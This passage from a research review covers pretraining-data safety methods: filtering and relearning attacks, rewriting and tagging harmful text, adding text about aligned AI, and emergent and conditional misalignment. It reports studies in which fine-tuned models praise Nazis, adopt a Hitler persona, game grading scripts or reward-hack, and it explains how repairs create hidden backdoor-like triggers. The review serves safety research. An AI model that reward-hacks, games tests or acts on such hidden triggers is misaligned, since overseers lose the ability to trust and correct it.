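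A relearning test is still worth running, but a developer should treat the result as the speed of one particular attack. A developer can improve the test by trying several scalings, step sizes and training methods on both the filtered model and an unfiltered twin, and reporting the fastest result for each. Training the twin is expensive, but without it a developer can't tell whether a slow result comes from the filter or from the way the model learns.

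### How little text may be enough

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also measured how long the effect of filtering lasts, and their results were much less encouraging. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to about 1 billion parameters on educational web pages. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content, then removed the most medical ones until they had cut 20% of the text. They then fine-tuned each filtered model on PubMed papers until it could predict medical text as well as one trained on unfiltered text.

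After filtering alone, restoring the largest model took only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. An attacker could collect that much text in an afternoon. The smallest model, with 113 million parameters, took 130,000 tokens, so the larger model was no harder to restore.

The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result is so far from the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which probably takes less text than learning enough facts to answer exam questions. Medicine is also a broad subject, so a filter that removes the most medical fifth of the web will leave much related text behind. The number of tokens a filter resists therefore means little unless the reader also knows what the model had to recover.

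Glarou and Jaggi propose using some of the removed text as a negative example. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on the most medical pages, making the model worse at predicting them. The table compares how many PubMed tokens were needed to restore the largest model after this method and others.

| Method | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|
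| Removing whole documents | 0.10 million |
| Removing whole documents, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million |
| Blanking out individual medical words | 0.23 million |
| Removing whole documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million |

Suppression during training made the model about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone, while unlearning afterwards made it only about 1.5 times harder. The objection about rescaling also applies here, since all four figures are relearning speeds. Glarou and Jaggi let the attacker choose the best step size and schedule for each model, which removes one source of misleading results. However, two million tokens is a small amount of text, and the method has not yet been tried on a model of useful size.

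The same experiment also measured what filtering does to neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents made the correct answers to medical questions much less probable, as intended, raising the error measure by 1.27. The measure also rose by 0.44 for biology questions and by 0.03 for general questions. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models separately on high-school and college biology, and they describe the effects of filtering on general abilities, including biology, as minor. But they left virology out of that test because it overlaps with the threat questions. A filter aimed at dangerous virology might still make a model less useful to people who study ordinary viruses, and an average over general tests would barely show it.

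### Where filtering fits, and who uses it

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models from other researchers, one of them trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into complying with harmful requests, and it was considerably easier to mislead with a prompt containing examples of compliance.

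Their suggested explanation is that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so deleting those documents removes most of what the model could have learned. But a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or help a criminal, and it may need to have seen some bad behaviour to recognise and refuse it. They present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence for it comes from small models. If it is right, a developer should delete detailed weapons-related biology but be cautious about deleting every hateful or violent page.

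O'Brien and colleagues cite documents in which Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic also say they remove harmful content from pretraining data. None of the documents gives precise details of what the company removed, how much, by what method or how it evaluated the result. Some describe open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, on which outsiders can run relearning tests. But the companies have not released matching versions trained without the filter, so outsiders can't separate the filter's effect from the effects of everything else in training.

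## Rewriting, tagging and replacing harmful pretraining text

Deleting harmful text also removes examples from which a model could learn to recognise harm and refuse to help with it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) therefore kept much of the harmful text in their pretraining data. They rewrote the milder pages, turned the worst into refusals, and also tried leaving unsafe text intact with a warning tag. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models complied with far fewer harmful requests than a model trained on the raw text. A model trained only on the safe pages complied with slightly more than the raw-text model did.

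### Scoring pages for harm

Maini and colleagues had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini score a sample of web pages from 0 (safe for anyone) to 5 (content such as hate speech or instructions for a crime). Mild swearing gets a 1, and stereotypes or moderate violence get a 3. The scale is strict, since even a brief mention of politics or religion can get a 2.

To score a whole pretraining dataset, they used two other classifiers. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open language model given the same scoring instructions. The other was a much smaller model that they had fine-tuned on pages with known scores. Each page got the higher of the two scores.

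This rule raises recall, because a harmful page goes unflagged only if both classifiers miss it. Of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, Qwen alone flagged 89%, the small model 77% and the combination 95%. A simple profanity checker flagged 3%.

The rule also raises the false positive rate, because one mistaken classifier is enough to flag a safe page. One model the researchers tried as a scorer gave a 3 to a page of Christmas worksheets for small children, citing "illegal activity". But a false flag does less damage than it would if flagged pages were deleted, because the page returns to the training data in rewritten form.

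The classifiers were worse at judging how harmful a page was. Of the pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 3 or above, the combination put only 75% in that range. The rest got lower scores, so some would have received milder treatment than they needed.

### A treatment for each level of harm

The table shows what happened to pages at each level, with invented examples.

| Score | Treatment | Invented example |
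|---|---|---|
| 0 | Keep the page | A recipe for lentil soup stays as it is. |
| 1–3 | Rewrite it with an explanation | "Old people are useless with computers" becomes a teacher's talk about why some people believe this and why the stereotype is unfair. |
| 4–5 | Turn it into a request and a refusal | A post about breaking into a classmate's email becomes a conversation. One person asks how to do it, and the other politely declines, explains that it would invade the classmate's privacy and suggests talking to the classmate instead. |
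| 4–5 | Turn the refusal into an article | The same conversation becomes a short web page about respecting other people's private messages. |
| Any unsafe score | Keep the page and add a tag | The original post about the email account stays intact, with a special tag at about one position in twenty. |

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the text using twelve sets of instructions, each for a different format, such as a textbook chapter, a podcast or a conversation between a parent and a child. The researchers typically instructed it to keep every idea, explain why the sensitive ones were sensitive, and make each sentence safe to read on its own. Early versions of the instructions produced bland summaries that skipped important details. The researchers got better results when they asked for a script that a teacher could read aloud to students.

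Rewriting can still lose facts. In one example from Maini and colleagues, the original page describes a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and mentions that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The rewrite is a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynching was. The published excerpt of the rewrite omits the town, the year and the souvenirs.

### What each treatment contributed

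Attack success here means the share of harmful requests, taken from four standard test sets, that a model complied with. Before the test, every model received the same instruction training, which included safety examples, and was then fine-tuned on school maths problems. Fine-tuning on material unrelated to safety, such as these problems, often weakens a model's safety training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success | Average on nine general tests |
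|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| The same, plus moral articles | 20.0% | 42.9% |
| The same, plus the tag, with a special method of generating answers | about 8% | not reported |

Filtering alone made the model five points worse. Like O'Brien and colleagues, Maini and colleagues suspect that a model needs to see some harmful text to learn how to respond to it. The five-point difference could partly be chance, but *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) supports their explanation. There, adding toxic text to the pretraining data made models more toxic if nobody intervened afterwards. But prompting the models or adjusting their internal activity to reduce toxicity worked better on a model whose data was 10% toxic than on one trained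 on clean data.

The rewritten pages cut attack success by 10 points, the refusals by 8.5 and the moral articles by 5. The articles therefore brought the smallest gain, although Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest. Adding the articles did produce the mixture with the lowest attack success rate. The treatments were added in a fixed order, so the articles might have helped more if they had come first.

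The researchers don't report results for a model trained on the raw text plus the refusals and articles, so it's unclear whether a developer who adds good examples also needs to remove the bad ones.

An ordinary safety test would have missed most of these differences, because all the models seemed about equally safe straight after instruction training. Before that training, the standard model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the model trained on the treated data completed 11%. The differences reappeared after the maths training.

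The general test scores hardly changed, but it is less clear whether the treated model refuses too much. Maini and colleagues gave their models 300 harmless requests that sound harmful and report no apparent loss of helpfulness, though they mention a modest downside from excessive refusals in their introduction.

### How the tag works when the model answers

During training, the tag appears only in unsafe text, so the model learns to predict it there. The developer can then use the probability the model assigns to the tag to detect harmful text. Maini and colleagues call their method SafeBeam.

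SafeBeam is a version of beam search, which builds several possible answers in parallel, one token at a time. At each step, SafeBeam extends each answer with several of the most probable next tokens. For each of these candidates, it calculates the probability that the model would produce the tag next. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities, then keeps the most fluent of the rest. For example, if four candidates have tag probabilities of 40%, 10%, 2% and 1%, SafeBeam drops the first two, even if they are the most fluent.

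The rule always discards half the candidates. If all four are harmless, it discards two good ones, and if all four are harmful, it keeps the two least suspicious.

Together, the tag and SafeBeam reduced attack success from 20% to about 8%, but the experiment added both at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Like output monitoring, SafeBeam protects a model only when the developer hosts it.

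Maini and colleagues also tried introducing the tag only during instruction training, which takes far less work. That model's attack success rate was about 30% after the maths training, and they conclude that the tag has to be in the pretraining data. The comparison probably exaggerates the importance of tagging during pretraining, though, because the model with the late tag had apparently gone through standard pretraining, without the rewritten pages, refusals or articles.

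### When to introduce the altered text

Several of the same researchers then tested whether it matters when the altered text is introduced. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. One model had the altered text from the start. Others trained only on safe pages until the altered text was added after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and one trained on safe pages throughout.

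The best time to introduce the altered text depended on how the model generated its answers. With ordinary sampling, models were safest before and after instruction training if they first got the altered text after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag goes with. In line with this, Sam and colleagues found that starting early made it easier to tell safe text from unsafe text using the model's internal activity, especially when the data included tags.

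With SafeBeam, models with a delayed start resisted a stronger attack much better than models with an early start, reversing the result for weaker attacks. The stronger attack used an automated search to find strings of characters that make a model comply. Under ordinary sampling, timing made no noticeable difference to how well models resisted it.

Before instruction training, the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe of the four, at least with ordinary sampling. This agrees with the earlier result that filtering alone can make a model less safe.

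Sam and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a good grasp of language. A model that starts on the altered text earlier also trains on more of it, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But quantity alone can't explain the results, because the models trained on the most altered text weren't always the safest. The researchers sampled each model's answers five times but seem to have trained only one model for each starting point, so small differences between the 20% and 60% starting points may not replicate.

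The model trained on altered text from the start averaged 37.2% on seven general tests, while the others averaged between 35.6% and 36.7%. The gap was much larger on a trivia test, where that model scored 12.7% and the one trained only on safe pages scored 6.0%. Rewriting could have preserved facts that filtering removed. But Maini and colleagues found almost no such difference on the same test, so the evidence that rewriting preserves knowledge is still weak.

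Starting at around 20% looks like the better choice for a model that others will download, because its developer can't count on them using SafeBeam. A company that controls how its model generates answers has more reason to use tags from the beginning, but should also test the model against optimised attacks.

### A warning over text left intact

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, tested keeping harmful passages and putting a warning above them. The test used computer code, and the warning did little good.

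Enkhbayar fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on programming examples that included insecure code. In one version of the data, the insecure code came with warnings such as "DO NOT USE". Another version presented it as correct. When asked for ordinary programs, such as database queries and login systems, the model trained with warnings wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its answers, compared with 83.3% for the model trained without them and 16.7% for the original model. The model trained with warnings also copied the warning into every answer, so it had apparently learned the warning and the insecure code as a single pattern.

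Enkhbayar doesn't say how many answers these percentages come from, but they all fit a sample of 30 per model. If that was the sample size, the models trained with and without warnings differed by only two answers, and the same result would be plausible even if warnings really reduced insecure code by 20 percentage points. The study is much better evidence that warnings don't prevent most of the learning than that they have no effect.

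Unlike adding a warning, rewriting is supposed to remove what a model could copy. For example, a page can explain why a certain kind of database query is dangerous without showing one. Enkhbayar tested something close to this by training a model on prose about security flaws that contained no code. That model wrote insecure code in 33.3% of its answers, far less than the 76.7% with warnings. This is still twice the original model's rate, but with only 30 answers from each model, that difference could easily be chance.

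So the study conflicts less with *Safety Pretraining* than its headline result suggests. The experiments also differ in method. Enkhbayar fine-tuned a finished model and counted how often it wrote bad code in response to innocent requests. Maini and colleagues changed the pretraining data and counted how often a model complied with harmful requests. Nobody seems to have run the direct test, which would be to pretrain two matched models, one on harmful pages with warnings added and the other on rewritten versions of the same pages.

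Unlike a rewrite, a tag leaves the harmful text intact, but Enkhbayar's result helps explain how it can still be useful. The model learns the label together with the content, so it tends to predict the label when it is about to produce that content, and SafeBeam relies on this tendency. Without SafeBeam or some other check on the output, there is little reason to think that a tag would stop a model from learning the text around it.

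A conflict remains if a poor rewrite adds an explanation but leaves the dangerous passage intact. Maini and colleagues found that harmful phrases were much less common in their rewritten pages but not absent, as they expected for pages that discuss sensitive subjects. A developer could check for poor rewrites by deleting the explanations from a sample of pages and scoring what is left.

Enkhbayar also tried to undo the learning. Telling the model to write secure code didn't help, and neither did switching off several internal features linked to insecure code while the model ran. Fine-tuning the model with those features switched off reduced the rate to zero. These results need repeating, partly because the starting rates are inconsistent. In one test, telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%, but the main experiment had found a rate of 76.7% without that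 instruction.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Developers can also keep the unwanted text and add better examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with text about AI systems. Much writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive or overpower their makers. The researchers suspected that a model trained on such text might behave that way when a prompt describes it as an AI.

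They compared models with 6.9 billion parameters and built their baseline from the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance*. To measure alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developers intend), they wrote 4,174 questions with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the new system faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own.

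About two-thirds of the questions came from articles and similar sources. For each of these, other AI models wrote thousands of news stories, research papers, film summaries and other documents about similar situations. In one set, the AI takes the aligned action, and in the other it takes the misaligned one. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text. The remaining questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they test whether the effect spreads beyond the situations in the added text.

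The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the result after the usual instruction and safety training, with a request in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
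| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Unfiltered, plus misaligned AI at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Unfiltered, plus aligned AI at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than filtering. The filter was also wasteful, flagging 9.3% of the pretraining documents with a word list that includes "transformer", which can mean a part of electrical equipment as well as a type of AI model. Adding the aligned documents to filtered rather than unfiltered data lowered the rate after further training from 9% to 7%. The researchers conclude that this improvement is too small to justify the effort of filtering.

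A developer who already has a model could try the method without pretraining again. For the versions marked "at the end", Tice and colleagues trained a fully pretrained model on another billion tokens, half of them from the added documents. This used less than a tenth as much added text as spreading it throughout pretraining, and after further training the aligned versions did equally well.

The documents about misaligned AI made the model slightly worse at first when they were spread throughout pretraining, but after further training it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct, much as *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* found for toxicity. When the same kind of text came at the end, the model was still worse than the baseline after further training.

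Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned action and decides against it. The model evidently didn't learn to copy the rejected action. This fits the distinction between discussing something harmful and reproducing it under a warning, although choosing between two written options is a very different task from writing insecure code.

### How far the added text can be trusted

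The test closely resembled the training text. The researchers based their documents on the article questions. They held back the textbook questions, but those cover similar dangers in the same two-choice format. When they instead added fiction about kind and loyal AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with an AI companion, the model did much worse on the questions than it did with the targeted documents. They acknowledge that the resemblance between documents and questions may be the main reason for the difference.

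Ordinary training can also produce low scores on this test. OLMo 2, an open model of about the same size trained without the added documents, chose the misaligned action 8% of the time with the same system prompt, about as often as the best models in the table. This suggests that the unfiltered baseline was easy to improve on, but it doesn't show that the added text is useless, because OLMo 2's training differed in many other ways. Tice and colleagues also trained each version only once, because each run took about 20,000 hours of processor time.

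However, the average score on seven general tests fell slightly, from 49% to between 45% and 47%, though some of that drop may be normal variation between training runs.

Tice and colleagues checked whether later fine-tuning would undo the improvement. After they trained the models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, the rates stayed roughly the same. But when they fine-tuned all four main versions on answers that recommended dangerous medical treatments, risky investments or reckless sports, every version gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. None of the pretraining mixtures was consistently more resistant than the others. One model that had trained on the aligned documents and then on risky financial advice recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

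## The insecure-code dataset and repairs that leave a hidden trigger

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, the problem that Tice and colleagues failed to prevent. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

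A developer may not want to delete such examples from a dataset, or may find them only after training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three repairs that keep the bad examples: mixing them with good ones, training on good ones afterwards, and changing the requests so that the bad answers look justified. All three could make a model look safe in ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour often came back when the test questions resembled the bad training data.

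### How a narrow fault spreads

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets. One paired the same programming requests with secure answers. The other kept the insecure answers, but the users asked for them for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class on security. Neither dataset caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so insecure code alone couldn't explain the problem. Betley and colleagues suggested that the implied motive mattered. Giving users insecure code without telling them seems malicious, and a model trained on such answers may learn to be malicious too, whereas giving a teacher flawed examples on request is helpful.

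The usual test for emergent misalignment uses eight open-ended questions, including how to make a quick buck, what the model would do as ruler of the world, and what a woman who has had enough of her husband should do. Researchers collect 100 answers to each question, and a judge model scores each answer for harm and coherence.

Dubiński and colleagues report that GPT-4o trained on the insecure code, without any repair, gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts were altered to resemble programming work. They use the term "conditional misalignment" for misalignment that appears only with such a cue. The repairs mostly removed the misalignment that appears without a cue.

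### Mixing in good examples

In the first mixing experiment, the researchers had a language model write ordinary recipes for dishes without fish and poisonous ones for fish and seafood. A recipe for baked cod, for example, included a tablespoon of crushed oleander leaves. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and the newer GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It also did as well as the original model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. But some answers were misaligned when the researchers added references to fish or the sea to the questions, none of which asked for a recipe. The rate was 1.4% for a question about guests for a seafood dinner party, 4.3% for one about making money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7% for one about being bored on a fishing trip.

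The separation was less complete in GPT-4.1. The paper's main text reports a rate of zero on ordinary questions for every mixture, but its appendix shows GPT-4.1 misbehaving on several of these questions even with 10% poisonous recipes. A test using ordinary questions might therefore have caught that model.

The second experiment mixed the original insecure code with everyday chats in which GPT-4.1 answered users' questions helpfully. This time the cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a program.

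| Share of insecure code | Model | Misaligned, ordinary test | Misaligned, Python string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Replacing 10% of the insecure code with good examples was enough to make GPT-4o look almost harmless without the cue. Further cutting the insecure code from 90% to 20% of the data lowered GPT-4o's rate of misalignment with the cue by less than three percentage points. Some misalignment still appeared with the cue even when 5% of the data was insecure code.

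Cues other than that exact system prompt also raised the rate. One was putting a question inside the code of a web application. Another, with a smaller effect, was a note that the user was a professional Python programmer, which plenty of real users would say. In another version, the researchers trained DeepSeek-V3.1, an open Chinese model, on a mixture of ordinary chat and bad advice about computer security. The cue there was an ordinary request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

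The average rate of misaligned answers when the cue was present rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for some individual questions didn't. When a user offered GPT-4o one wish, for instance, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share and became rarer as the researchers added more insecure code. They trained six models at each of three shares to make sure this wasn't chance. So a developer can't assume that halving the bad data makes every kind of failure less likely.

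### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can continue training on better data instead of changing the old data. To test this, the researchers took models trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned them on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat.

After training on 10,000 good examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions (the paper gives the rate as 0% in one place and 0.1% in another). With the Python prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the ordinary rate. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

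The difference comes from very few answers, since three models answering eight questions 100 times each produce 2,400 answers, and 0.41% of those is about ten. The paper sometimes calls the remaining misalignment substantial, which seems too strong for this experiment. With the same Python prompt, the model trained on a mixture with 20% insecure code had given misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The two experiments didn't use matched amounts of data, but they suggest that good examples remove more of the misalignment when they come last.

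Some of it persisted, though. The same pattern appeared when the good examples came from another dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples.

The problem looks worse in a more realistic case. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to get a high score in training. Dubiński and colleagues report that standard safety training then removed the resulting misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent, carrying out tasks instead of just talking. The safety training had used chat-like prompts. The cue in this case was a whole type of work that companies increasingly give to these models.

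### Making the bad answers look justified

The third repair changes the request and leaves the bad answer as it is. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction requesting or permitting the bad behaviour to the training examples. The model can then treat the behaviour as obedience to an unusual instruction. The developer removes that instruction when the model is deployed. The warnings Enkhbayar put above insecure code gave the assistant no such reason to write it.

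The teaching version of the insecure-code dataset works in a similar way, except that the users explain their purpose in many different wordings. It had looked harmless in the original study. Dubiński and colleagues retested it by placing the eight questions inside a classroom request, which said the user was preparing class materials for a legitimate purpose. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time on average, including one that said women belong in the kitchen, while GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time. The classroom request even stated that the answer would contain no intentional errors, the opposite of what the training requests had said. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the request alone didn't cause the misaligned answers.

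For inoculation itself, the researchers trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every insecure-code example. As expected, the same prompt later brought out malicious answers, but so did some harmless prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Up to 31% of the answers were misaligned, depending on the system prompt. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

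Another dataset had a persona planted in 90 of its roughly 3,090 examples, where the assistant answered personal questions as Adolf Hitler would have, for instance by naming Wagner as his favourite composer. Those questions all asked for the same odd answer format. After ordinary training, models questioned in that format without a system prompt gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers also trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, four never claimed to be Hitler and three did so in at most 1% of answers. When the researchers restored the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%.

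In models trained without inoculation, that prompt had lowered the rate from 31% to zero. This is the paper's clearest evidence that the repair created a new trigger. The evidence for some of the looser triggers is weaker. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought back the Hitler persona in many inoculated models, but it had already raised the rate to 69% in models trained without inoculation. A prompt telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also worked as a trigger, and a tester would be unlikely to guess it.

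The wording of the inoculation prompt matters a great deal. When it asked for a reply that a well-known 20th-century person might have given, none of the models claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt. With the exact prompt, they claimed to be Hitler 90% of the time. Close paraphrases also triggered the claim, but prompts that left out "well-known" or "20th-century" did not. This trigger was much narrower, though some other prompts still increased misaligned answers generally. Dubiński and colleagues caution against generalising from two prompts.

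### The model's own answers, and its reasoning

In most of these experiments, another model had written the bad answers. A model trained on them learns the other model's writing style as well as the behaviour, so training has to change it more. With on-policy data, the model writes the bad answers itself while following the inoculation prompt. The prompt then already accounts for the answers, so there should be less left to learn.

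To test it, Dubiński and colleagues gave models an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers to trivia questions, such as that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. They discarded some answers by an arbitrary rule, such as rejecting every answer containing a word that starts with "a", because a model learns almost nothing from training on exactly what it would have written anyway. They also repeated the classroom experiment with insecure code that GPT-4.1 had written. The table shows how often each model gave misaligned answers to the eight questions when given the training instruction or a similar request.

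| Bad behaviour in training | Model | Answers by another model | Its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Wrong trivia answers, presented as a game | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Wrong trivia answers, presented as a game | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

The effect ranges from a complete cure to almost nothing. A further experiment suggests why Qwen3-32B seemed not to benefit. Researchers had five models write wrong trivia answers, then sorted the answers by how improbable each was for the model to be trained. When Qwen was trained on the answers most probable for it, 2.7% of its test answers were misaligned. With less probable ones, the rate rose as high as 15.8%. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek were 0.2% and 8.7%. The effect therefore probably depends on how improbable the text is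 for the model being trained, and who wrote the text is only a rough guide to that.

Reasoning traces, the notes a model writes before it answers, may help for a related reason. The model might write in a trace that the user wants a wrong answer, which explains the answer that follows. The researchers trained DeepSeek on wrong answers from Qwen, once with the traces and once without. With the inoculation prompt present, 3.1% of answers were misaligned after training with traces and 6.3% after training without them. The paper compares both with the 18.4% in the table, but that figure came from a separate dataset, apparently with shorter answers, so only the difference between 6.3% and 3.1% can be attributed to the traces.

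### Why good examples teach the cue

Dubiński and colleagues think that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts a model's general behaviour and ties the bad behaviour to features of the training prompts. The repairs act mainly on the shift in general behaviour.

If a model trains only on insecure code, becoming malicious everywhere would fit the examples well, because nothing in the data contradicts it. If the developer adds ordinary chat with helpful answers, a model that is malicious everywhere will do badly on the chat, but one that is malicious only when the prompt looks like programming will do well on both. The added examples therefore teach the model to treat programming-like prompts as the cue for misbehaving. None of them shows good behaviour in response to a code template. The developer's ordinary test also consists of chat, so it measures only the behaviour that the repair has corrected.

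An inoculation prompt can become a cue in the same way, because the model sees it with every bad example and never with a good one. This resembles a planted backdoor, except that nobody chose the trigger and it's possible that nobody knows what it is.

### When dilution makes bad data stronger

In those experiments, the bad data alone was enough to misalign a model, and the good data confined the damage. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instead found bad data that had almost no effect until they diluted it.

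One of their datasets consisted of 970 examples from a collection in which an assistant games the scoring rule on small, low-stakes tasks. Each had an inoculation prompt saying that the only goal was to satisfy the grading script. After training on all 970, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, was hardly misaligned. With the inoculation prompt present, 6.7% of its answers to the general questions were bad, compared with 4.3% before training. The researchers then replaced four-fifths of the examples with the model's own honest answers to similar tasks, under a normal assistant prompt. The rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, even though the model had seen only about 194 bad examples. With the normal prompt the rate was 4.5%, so a test using only that prompt would have missed the problem.

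These are the highest rates reached during training, averaged over three runs, so the final models may have misbehaved somewhat less often. Other experiments show a much larger effect. In one, Qwen3-8B was told to speak only German while it wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists, which contained no German words, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, a copy trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everybody else in English. Training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps had no such effect, so the extra training wasn't the cause.

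Clarke and colleagues explain this with a small statistical model. Every bad example contains both a task (continuing a list of numbers) and a cue (the name Michael), and either could be the reason for the bad behaviour. Let *u* be the part that the trained model attributes to the task and *v* the part it attributes to the cue. The bad examples fit perfectly if *u* + *v* = 1. But training favours small changes to the original model, and this works as if there were already *a* good examples with only the task and *c* good examples with only the cue. With *P* bad examples and *G* added good examples that have the task but not the cue, the best compromise minimises

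*P*(1 − *u* − *v*)² + (*a* + *G*)*u*² + *cv*²

Solving this for the cue gives

*v* = 1 ÷ (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *G*))

The task takes up most of the prompt and the cue is one word, so the model can tie the bad behavior to the task with a smaller change. This makes *a* much smaller than *c*, and Clarke and colleagues use 50 and 1,500 as illustrative values. With 5,000 bad examples and no good ones, *v* is about 3%. The model ties the behavior to the task, so it doesn't appear in conversations that don't involve lists of numbers. With 100,000 good examples, that association no longer fits the data, and *v* rises to 76%. The researchers chose the constants to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness to the measured 72% isn't independent evidence. The formula also doesn't explain why enough bad data sometimes works without any good examples mixed in.

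The explanation does correctly predict that the good data must resemble the bad. In the cheating experiment, replacing the honest answers with general instructions gave a rate of 9.7%, and replacing them with school maths problems gave 6.0%, no more than the bad data alone. The explanation also predicts that the effect won't appear without a cue. When the researchers removed the names from every example in nine versions of the number experiment, the German answers disappeared each time. They suggest that developers who combine data from several sources could first remove each source's distinctive templates and tags, but they haven't tested this as a defence.

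A developer screening data therefore can't prove a batch harmless by training a test model on it alone. The batch may have no effect by itself and still create a hidden trigger when combined with a larger dataset that contains similar but honest examples. It isn't known how often this happens in practice. The language experiments used two small models and purpose-built data, and the researchers haven't tested pretraining.

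### What the repairs still achieve

A hidden trigger is usually better than open misbehaviour, and the repairs often reduce misbehaviour even when the trigger is present. In one of the classroom experiments, GPT-4.1 trained on unexplained insecure code gave misaligned answers 57.7% of the time to the ordinary questions and 64.1% with the classroom wording. After training on the version in which users asked for the flaws, the rates were 0.2% and 8.0%. When later given an inoculation prompt, DeepSeek models trained on wrong trivia answers were misaligned in 18–25% of answers if they had been trained without that prompt, and in less than 9% if they had been trained with it. The main exception is the Hitler persona, where inoculation made one prompt far more dangerous.

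The value of a repair also depends on how often the trigger appears. A trigger that is one unusual sentence may never appear unless someone is looking for it. But if anything that looks like programming is a trigger, it will appear constantly in a coding assistant's inputs.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75–90% in Anthropic's production reinforcement learning, and that the company had begun to use it in training its Claude models. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that it may have worked better there because Anthropic's models learned from their own answers and wrote out their reasoning, and because cheating on a task is probably less closely tied to malice than imitating Hitler is. When MacDiarmid and colleagues instead inserted the permission to cheat into finished transcripts and fine-tuned a model on those, misalignment remained,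 especially in agent tasks.

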